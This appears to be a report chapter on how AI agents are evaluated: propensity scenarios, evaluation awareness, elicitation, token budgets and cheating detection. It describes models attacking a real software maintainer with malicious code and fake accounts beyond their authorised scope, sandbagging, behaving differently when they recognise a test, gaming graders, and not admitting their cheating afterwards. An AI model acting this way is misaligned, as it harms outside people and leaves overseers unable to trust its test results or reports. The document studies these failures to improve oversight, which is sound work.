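An agent can do harm even when its user means well and nobody has planted an instruction. In the earlier example, the agent's fastest way to recover a lost file is to break into the mail server. One clear success is enough to show that it can break in, but to measure its propensity, testers need to know how often it would do so during ordinary work. UK AISI calls measuring propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem".

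An agent's propensity to break in is hard to measure because it depends on the situation. An agent that asks the administrator for help may behave differently when the administrator doesn't reply. Testers can only measure a rate for each kind of situation, and they have to guess which kinds the agent will meet.

The behaviour may also be rare. Suppose the agent breaks in once in every 1,000 jobs. If companies give it 100,000 such jobs a year, it will break in about 100 times. But testers who run 300 jobs have a 74% chance of seeing no break-ins.

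The third difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good score does not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

### Scenarios with a chance to misbehave

Testers usually give the agent an ordinary goal and leave open a way to reach it by deceiving somebody, overstepping its permissions or taking resources it doesn't need. The instructions don't suggest this route. Testers then change one factor at a time. They might run 100 jobs in which the agent can restore a lost file from a backup, and 100 in which the backup is damaged. If the agent breaks into a mail server to get the file twice in the first set and 30 times in the second, the damaged backup explains most of the break-ins. If the testers had also changed who owned the server, they could not tell which change caused the increase.

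Testers need to present the same opportunity to misbehave in many different scenarios, because a model may react to a quirk in any one of them. They also need to decide beforehand what counts as misbehaviour. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations in which models assist researchers inside an AI company. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by the four models it tested, but two of them often refused to do the research, which also delays the work but doesn't deceive anyone.

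Offering such opportunities on real systems would be reckless, so testers often use a second language model to simulate the agent's environment. The agent types a command, and the second model writes a plausible reply. UK AISI uses a tool called Petri for this. The agent's actions have no effect outside the simulation, and testers can create a new scenario by writing a few pages of text instead of spending months building it. However, the simulator can contradict itself or invent something implausible, and the agent may notice.

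### The replay of a real attack

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, which gave the institute an opportunity to study the model's propensities. The model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target is expected to install. In its notes, the model described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the test's designers had made them up. This raised the question of whether the model would have stopped if its notes had made clear that the people were real.

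To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the end of the task in simulation. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model write a summary and continue from that. The researchers produced such a summary from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words like "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers fell outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. In some runs the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, with Petri supplying the replies to its commands. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

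The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25.

An agent that attacks somebody in 12% of runs after an explicit ban is not safe to leave unsupervised. But the ban stopped 22 of 25 attacks, while 16 statements of fact stopped none, so the model seems to have responded much more to an order than to information about who would get hurt. The summary was also contradictory, because even with all the clarifications it listed the malicious code change among the next steps, beside a note that the change would not help solve the task. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the rate includes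 runs in which nothing reached the maintainer.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behavior depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, the result casts doubt on an easy kind of propensity test, in which testers describe a situation and ask the model what it would do.

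The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning leans towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument for the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one too. Another was that the date was 2026, though that was the correct year. All the bad arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer was real, so the model didn't need bad arguments to reach that conclusion.

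Mythos 5 also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went on, which is harder to explain away. A judge model examined what the agent had learned in the meantime and found that the new evidence suggested the maintainer had no link to the test in 18 of 25 runs, and suggested a link in one.

### Anthropic's account of the same incident

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, on the same day in October 2026. The paper reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of the original test. Anthropic then replayed the most serious run from different points, also without real internet access.

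Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays started from early points. This fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. In replays started midway through the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum".

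UK AISI's finding that information about real people made no difference agrees with Anthropic's 5%. That figure is a better comparison than the 13% because UK AISI intervened after the model had already created an account and posted a booby-trapped bug report. Anthropic also put the early warning into the model's own reasoning, where it may carry more weight than a fact in a summary. Together the studies suggest that a model's propensity to start an attack is distinct from its propensity to abandon one. A scenario that always begins with a fresh task will not measure the propensity to abandon an attack.

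Both analyses found that newer models behaved better. Bot Mutiny reports that newer models began the attack in between 0% and 13% of Anthropic's replays. But the replays placed those models in a history written by another model, which they might never have produced themselves. The two organisations disagree about the cause of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

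### A hundred invented scenarios

A replay shows what models do in one situation. To learn whether the incident was a one-off, UK AISI generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, they read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes for itself before it acts, to see why.

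| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
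| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom, both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside the rules. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it couldn't see how to carry one out, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Differences in capability may partly explain why the rate rises from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because it reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on text before the test was over.

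UK AISI had already used this test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). UK AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the rates in the table do not apply to the public versions. The rates also come only from hacking challenges, where the task is to attack systems, and may not predict how the same models behave in other work, such as accounting.

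### Detecting that a model recognises a test

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If the model thinks it is in a simulation, it may do things that it would avoid in a real setting, and the test will overstate its tendency to do them. If it realises that its conduct is being tested, it may behave unusually well. UK AISI therefore looked separately for signs that the models thought they were in a simulation and for signs that they suspected an alignment test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people have given it.

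The most direct method is to read the model's reasoning text. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. UK AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replay for this reason. The attacks in the scenarios still broke the task rules the model had been given, so the 32% still has some meaning, but nobody can say how much lower it would be if the scenarios had looked like the real internet.

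Järviniemi and colleagues used two methods to measure how often models suspected an alignment test, and the results were very different. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards, in an open question, what the test was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted the thought, so the 45% shows how often the model could work out the purpose, not how often the purpose affected what it did. But a tester who had read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model rarely suspected an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models showed much more awareness by both methods, and they had the lowest attack rates.

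Another approach is to compare a realistic version of a scenario with an artificial one. In the lost-file test, the artificial version might have tidy invented names and a mail server with an implausibly convenient security hole, while the realistic one uses the layout and clutter of a real company's network. If the agent breaks in less often in the artificial version, and the job is equally hard in both, a likely cause is that it recognized the test. The comparison doesn't require the model to write anything about tests. But a capable model may recognize both versions as tests, and then the break-in rates will match even if recognition changes its behavior.

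### Why silence proves little

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test in its reasoning does not make the rest reliable, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model recognises the test in 40 of 100 runs but mentions it in only 10. Discarding those 10 leaves 90 runs, including 30 in which the model recognised the test. The share of compromised runs falls only from 40% to 33%.

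In its general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that rates of evaluation awareness are significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can sometimes look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity, and Anthropic's analyses of this kind indicated that Mythos 5 registered some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This work requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers may not have. Some testers see only a summary of the model's reasoning, which can omit a remark about being in a test. Developers could also train a model to stop making such remarks without reducing its ability to recognise tests.

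A model may also write that its surroundings are simulated when they are real. Mythos 5 did this while attacking a real person, and OpenAI found such awareness in 0.76% of its staff's own work with a model, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since a model that misbehaves whenever it judges its situation to be simulated is dangerous if that judgement is often wrong.

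### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a problem for capability tests too, because a model can sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. If a model recognises a test of attack skills and works out that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, it might leave some flaws unexploited. The testers would then report that it lacks the skill.

The same three kinds of evidence are useful here. Testers can search the reasoning text for plans to fail. They can present identical tasks once as a test of dangerous skills and once as routine work for a customer, and see whether the score changes. They can also look for unexplained gaps in skill. For example, a model that exploits 80% of flaws in web software but 10% of equally difficult flaws in mail software should be investigated further.

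A very low score on a multiple-choice test can reveal that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions gives about 25 right answers on average, and the chance of 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, or that the answer key is wrong. But this check would not detect a model that could get 90 and aims for 50. If the model misses the questions that a weaker model would miss, its results may look ordinary.

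Gaps can also have innocent causes. The model may have seen more web software in training, or its safeguards may have blocked the mail tasks. Testers can give the model worked examples and see whether the gap closes much faster than learning could explain. But good examples also help a model that had merely misunderstood the task, so a suspicious gap is a reason to investigate further. An ordinary-looking score is only weak evidence that the model did its best.

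### Whether these tests can support a claim of safety

Sceptics can point out that Opus 5.5, one of the newest models, tried to deliver malicious code in none of 300 runs, yet UK AISI still cannot say whether it is better behaved than Mythos 5 or better at spotting tests. They can also point out how poorly one assessment predicts another. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in overall behaviour, but in UK AISI's scenarios the rates were 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. Even allowing for the runs that Opus 4.8 did not finish, a reader of Anthropic's assessment would not have expected such a gap. Anthropic did warn in it that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

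The case for the tests is that a model has to recognise nearly all of them to hide a common behaviour. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of runs, and misbehaves at a rate *r* in the others. The chance that *n* independent runs show nothing is

[1 − (1 − *a*)*r*]^*n*.

With 300 runs, a true rate of 20% and recognition in 95% of runs, the chance of a clean result is about 5%, so a clean result would be fairly good evidence against a rate that high. If recognition rises to 99%, that chance rises to about 55%, and the test loses most of its value. Runs of similar scenarios are also not fully independent, since whatever reveals one as a test may reveal the others, so varied scenarios provide more evidence than extra repetitions of the same ones.

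Defenders of these tests are right that they can reveal behaviour that is common and not carefully hidden. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, six of eight models attempted attacks, including some that could easily have noticed the simulation. The sceptics have the stronger argument when the behaviour is rare or the model recognises almost every test, and running more tests of the same kind won't resolve their objection. A bad result is also easier to use than a good one, because a developer can act on an attack rate of 60% even if the true rate might be 40%.

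Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models, using its alignment assessment as one of four supports. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce bad behaviour, and an examination of how the company trained these models. The report argues separately that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm if the claim were wrong. It acknowledges as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

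## Drawing out what the model can do

Even when a model isn't sandbagging, it can score far below its ability because of how the testers set it up. In the ministry's network test, an agent might get halfway to the accounts server and then stop to ask for permission to continue. Nobody answers, the run ends, and the scoring program records a failure. The agent might have succeeded if one more sentence in the instructions had told it that it was working alone. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the level of ability it is meant to measure. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

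METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily they could be fixed. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and one fix works for nearly all tasks. Examples include refusals, bugs in the agent's software, and submitting an answer unchecked with most of the budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical point. METR also describes trade-offs, where a fix for one task causes trouble on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on long tasks. METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures even during the final test, for instance by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, but to leave real failures in the score. It based these guidelines on experience and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as it describes.

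### Keeping some questions back

Too much tuning causes the opposite error, making the model look more capable than it is. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 24 questions, and the model has a 50% chance on each question whichever prompt they use. The best-scoring prompt will get about 69% on average by luck alone, but only about 50% on new questions. Testers may also write hints into the prompt that help only with the questions they have seen.

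NAAIMES calls tuning on the questions that produce the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand;
- a tuning set of 70% to 80%, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set of 20% to 30%, which testers do not look at until they have finished tuning.

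A team with 100 questions might split them into sets of 4, 72 and 24. It reads the model's answers to the first set to check that the model understands the task, chooses its settings on the second, and runs the third with those settings to get the score it reports. Questions that are nearly identical should go in the same set, or the team will in effect have tuned on a question it meant to hold back.

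This caution makes the score much less precise. If the model gets 12 of the 24 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%, or 20 points either way. (A later section explains the calculation.) With 96 questions in the evaluation set, the interval would be 10 points either way. NAAIMES adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. A team with 2,000 questions could tune on 100 of them and report a score on the rest that is accurate to about 2 points. Even with 100 questions, a team that already has good settings from a similar model could reasonably tune on fewer than 72.

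Testers can't split a cyber range like The Last Ones this way, because it is one long task. They have to tune the agent on other tasks and hope the settings carry over.

### From the prompt to the number of attempts

Testers usually start with the prompt because it is easy to change. They can remove ambiguities, use the format the model expects, or have another language model suggest new wordings. UK AISI also tries prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. Its researchers report both failed and successful changes so that colleagues don't repeat them.

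The next step is to give the model a scaffold and tools. METR's minimum is a command line, room for the model to reason in writing, and some way to handle tasks too long for the model to take in at once. More elaborate scaffolds generate several candidate answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the scaffold has a huge effect on agent tests, especially for weaker models.

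Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. Its effect depends on the subject. *DeepSeek V4*, a web page that summarises the Chinese developer's own figures, gives scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off and at maximum effort. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 9.2 to 90.2, but on a broad test of knowledge it rose only from 82.9 to 87.5. Testers who left reasoning off would have missed almost all of the model's mathematical ability.

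The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers in a single run, stopping a run early if the model kept repeating itself. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, letting models answer again raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it.

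Somebody writing an attack program can get such feedback by running it, but a novice following a chemical recipe may have no similar check. Even the result without feedback is generous, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, and a real user might not know which to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

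Testers can also divide a fixed budget among several independent runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget into ten short runs and counting a success in any of them raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, the gain was only 3 points, and three of the newer models scored lower than they did with one long run. Those models seem to have needed the whole budget to finish.

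### How much a bigger budget reveals

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the token budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones, and averaged the gain over the six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
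| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small, probably because the typical budgets were already large, but on HealthBench a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that more tokens help where a model can use them to search, call tools or check its work. But their scaffold was simple, and a different one might have produced larger gains.

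UK AISI has found that larger token budgets have a strong effect in hacking, where models have many chances to check their work. In tests with Irregular, published in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, it found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. For about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so progress on hard tasks becomes steadily more expensive. A single run cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but the expense adds up when many tasks are each run several times.

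AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because it is probably an extrapolation. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

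The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, UK AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This seems to be because long tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones new models have improved on most. No model that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

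These results weaken any claim that a model "cannot" do something, because a score is only a lower bound on ability while the success rate is still rising with more tokens. Suppose the ministry's model solves 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 26% with 5 million. If each further doubling also adds 6 points, it will solve 44% with 40 million. If the ministry had decided to warn hospitals at 40%, whether it issued the warning would depend on the token limit the testers had set.

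Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but the AI Security Institute noted that the model's performance on the ranges was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A newer version of the same model later solved the range, so the earlier failure was weak evidence of what attackers might soon have. A claim that a model cannot complete a task is more defensible if it specifies the version, scaffold, budget and number of attempts.

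### Safeguards and servers

Testers usually want safeguards off when they measure a model's capabilities and on when they measure what the public can get from it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks developers for the means to turn safeguards on and off, and for access to fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning matters most when the weights are public or might be stolen, since an attacker could then fine-tune the model too. UK AISI also asks the developer's staff for advice on elicitation, because they usually know the model best. Sometimes testers only need to ask a few more times to get past a refusal, as UK AISI did when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task.

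The last choice is which company's servers run the model. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that bugs and instability at these providers cause more evaluation errors than anything else. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses differences between hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition. Each host's score was an average of 32 runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Durner reports that, on a set of difficult science questions, the copy on Amazon's cloud scored 6.3 points below those on the leading hosts, though its scores later improved.

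A tester can run a model's official weights on its own computers and compare each host's version with that copy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, began publishing such comparisons in August. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* provides a script for a cheaper check, which compares a host's results with the developer's published scores.

### The same set-up or the best one

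If every model gets the same prompt, scaffold and budget, a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models. But a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, so the common set-up may understate what both can do. NAAIMES recommends always marking answers by the same rules, and using the purpose of the test to decide how far to standardise everything else.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how this choice can become contentious. According to NIST, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance to avoid picking tests that favoured one side. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that CAISI also used a standard agent with budgets of 500,000 or 1 million tokens, weighted by type. It adds that critics thought a more ambitious scaffold would have shown the model to be stronger. In a text reposted as *Caisi states open models lag behind the American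 frontier*, CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

The critics' point would matter a great deal if CAISI had concluded that the model was too weak to be dangerous. It matters less for a ranking, because a better scaffold might also have improved the American models, but it still matters because one model may gain more than another. UK AISI faced the same problem when it compared open-weight models with closed ones, using 2.5 million tokens per task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that the comparison probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because AISI did not tune the set-up for them. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. This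 makes the ranking more convincing, although the scores remain lower bounds.

A government that wants to track progress, or choose between two models for its own staff, should therefore test every model with the same set-up, preferably at several budgets. To find out whether a model could help with a serious attack, it should use the best set-up it can find for that model. To support a claim about ordinary use, testers should copy ordinary users' settings.

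What counts as "best" also depends on the attacker. UK AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. The small criminal group in the ransom case might use a free scaffold and a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens, while a foreign intelligence service could have a team tune the model for months. If the ministry reports only a single maximum score, it may overstate the danger from the criminals and understate the danger from the intelligence service.

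### Knowing when to stop

Testers can always try another prompt, so METR has a rule for when to stop. The team should fix every spurious failure that appears on the tuning tasks, then continue until it has dealt with all the major kinds of failure. It may stop sooner if it has dealt with the five most important causes and new kinds keep appearing. The team should also be able to declare that it knows of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve them.

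For the token budget, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate *y* at the full budget *B* with the rate at half of it:

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀2.

The measure *g* estimates how many percentage points a tenfold larger token budget would add at the current pace. A value below 1 counts as a plateau. If a model solves 57% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, *g* is about 10, so the testers have stopped too early. By this test, all ten models were still improving on UK AISI's 71 hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens. However, the test sets a strict standard for a plateau, because with five attempts at each puzzle, two extra successes in the second half of the budget count as improvement.

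Models can also plateau for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Testers need to read the transcripts to tell whether a model is stuck on something it can't do or on a fault in the scaffold.

Irregular proposes another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 2% of runs succeed with a cap of $2 per run, 25% with a cap of $10 and 30% with a cap of $30. If every run uses its full budget, a success costs $100 at the $2 cap, $40 at the $10 cap and $100 at the $30 cap. The $10 cap is the most economical and may be a good guide to what a criminal group would spend. But stopping there would understate what the model can do, because the success rate keeps rising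 with a larger budget.

If a model scores far higher on the tuning set than on the held-back questions, the settings probably suit only the tuning questions, and METR suggests trying a less tuned version. With 72 tuning questions and 24 held-back ones, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance, but a gap of 25 would be more suspicious.

Researchers can test an elicitation procedure by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether testers find it. *The Elicitation Game* uses models trained to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and measures how well different techniques bring out those abilities without the password. It also notes that people have discovered hidden abilities in ordinary models, sometimes long after release. An institute should therefore retest an old model when a better elicitation technique appears, particularly if the model's weights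 are public and anyone can apply the technique.

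## Running tests safely and checking for cheating

Elicitation corrects scores that are too low. Scores can also be too high, because an agent with tools may reach the required result in a way the testers didn't intend. In the ministry's network test, the agent might find the password for the accounts server in a file that the testers forgot to delete. The scoring program would record a success, but the testers wouldn't know whether the agent can break into the server.

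### Two kinds of cheating

Hamin and Edelman, two researchers at CAISI, say that an agent cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. One form of cheating is solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a walkthrough on the internet. Unlike training data contamination, this happens during the test, so it can affect questions newer than the model. Another form is grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

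In late 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its past tests for both kinds of cheating. The table gives the share of runs that passed because the model cheated. Staff confirmed the cases by hand, but the search may have missed others, so the figures are minimums.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
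| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Read a later version of the software that contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks, or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (15 tasks on known flaws) | Produced the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

The SWE-bench figures are averages over five models, so they don't show the differences between models. All five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 1% of its 498 tasks this way. On Cybench, CAISI found that only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models, had solved puzzles with answers from the internet.

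The rate on CVE-Bench was much higher because a few tasks had loopholes that several models found. In one task, the agent had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead. A real attacker could do that too, but it doesn't show whether the agent can exploit the flaw. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by the benchmark's developers, reports that agents' success rates fell after the team closed loopholes.

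Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses were correct.

CAISI counts an unintended solution as cheating even if the testers never forbade it, because the score is wrong either way. CAISI's *Background* explains that loopholes also make comparisons unfair, since a model that respects the intent of the instructions loses to one that doesn't. Loopholes can change scores substantially. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15%.

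### What models report about their own cheating

UK AISI checked whether newer models cheated in its hacking tests. Its report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that gives a shortcut to the goal. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked computers other than the target, and some probed the testing software for the answer.

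More capable models did not cheat more often in these tests. But researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more often on them. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so skill at finding loopholes matters more there.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to detect cheating. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning text was not much more reliable, because they often wrote nothing about the forbidden action. In some cases, they considered whether it would be cheating and then went ahead.

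Cheating by models can significantly affect test results, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reviews the transcripts of all its published capability tests by hand and knows of no successful cheating in the results it reports. That assurance depends on how well the reviewers detect cheating, since AISI wouldn't know about any cases they missed. The review also takes time, which testers may not have before a model's release.

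### From a trial run to a corrected score

Testers therefore have to examine what an agent did. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of UK AISI, CAISI and METR, set out a procedure for this in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

Testers should do a small trial run before the main test to check that the task works and that the transcripts contain everything needed, including the instructions, the reasoning text, every command and its result, and any error messages. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also recommends recording what the scoring program received and how it determined the score, because scoring is a frequent source of error.

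People then read a sample of transcripts from both passes and failures. Dubois and colleagues suggest including successes that took suspiciously few steps and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones, since either may point to a shortcut. Reading transcripts can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks.

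People can't read every transcript of a large test, so a judge model searches the rest. Its rubric needs examples of what counts as cheating and what doesn't. The rubrics in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) also include a category for unexpected kinds of cheating. CAISI's judges at first mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, but they became much more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution. A few judges began to solve the task themselves. Judges also sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, which is one reason to have them cite the relevant messages.

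Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on refusals, a simpler problem than cheating. Models had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, and when the researchers read some transcripts, they found that agents were refusing to take key steps. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and tried the judge on 10 transcripts and then on 20. On 400 samples that a researcher had labelled, the judge's category matched the label 99% of the time.

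Cheating is rarer than refusal and harder to recognise, which makes the human check more difficult. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, a judge that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs will flag 288 transcripts, fewer than a third of which contain cheating. People can read all 288 and discard the false alarms, but finding the 10 that the judge missed is much harder. If they read 200 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they have only about a 19% chance of finding at least one.

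CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" judges that flag, for example, any use of the internet. Testers have more to read at first, but they miss fewer cases and can tighten the rubric later.

The next step is to correct the score. Say the ministry's agent passes 30 of 100 runs, and the review shows that it cheated in 6 of those 30. If the ministry counts the 6 as failures, the score is 24%. This is a fair way to compare models if the instructions stated the rule. CAISI now tells agents in its CVE-Bench tests that an attempt will fail if they cause the required effect without using the specified flaw. But the agent might have passed some of the 6 runs without cheating, so 24% could understate the danger. To measure capability, the ministry should close the loophole and repeat the runs.

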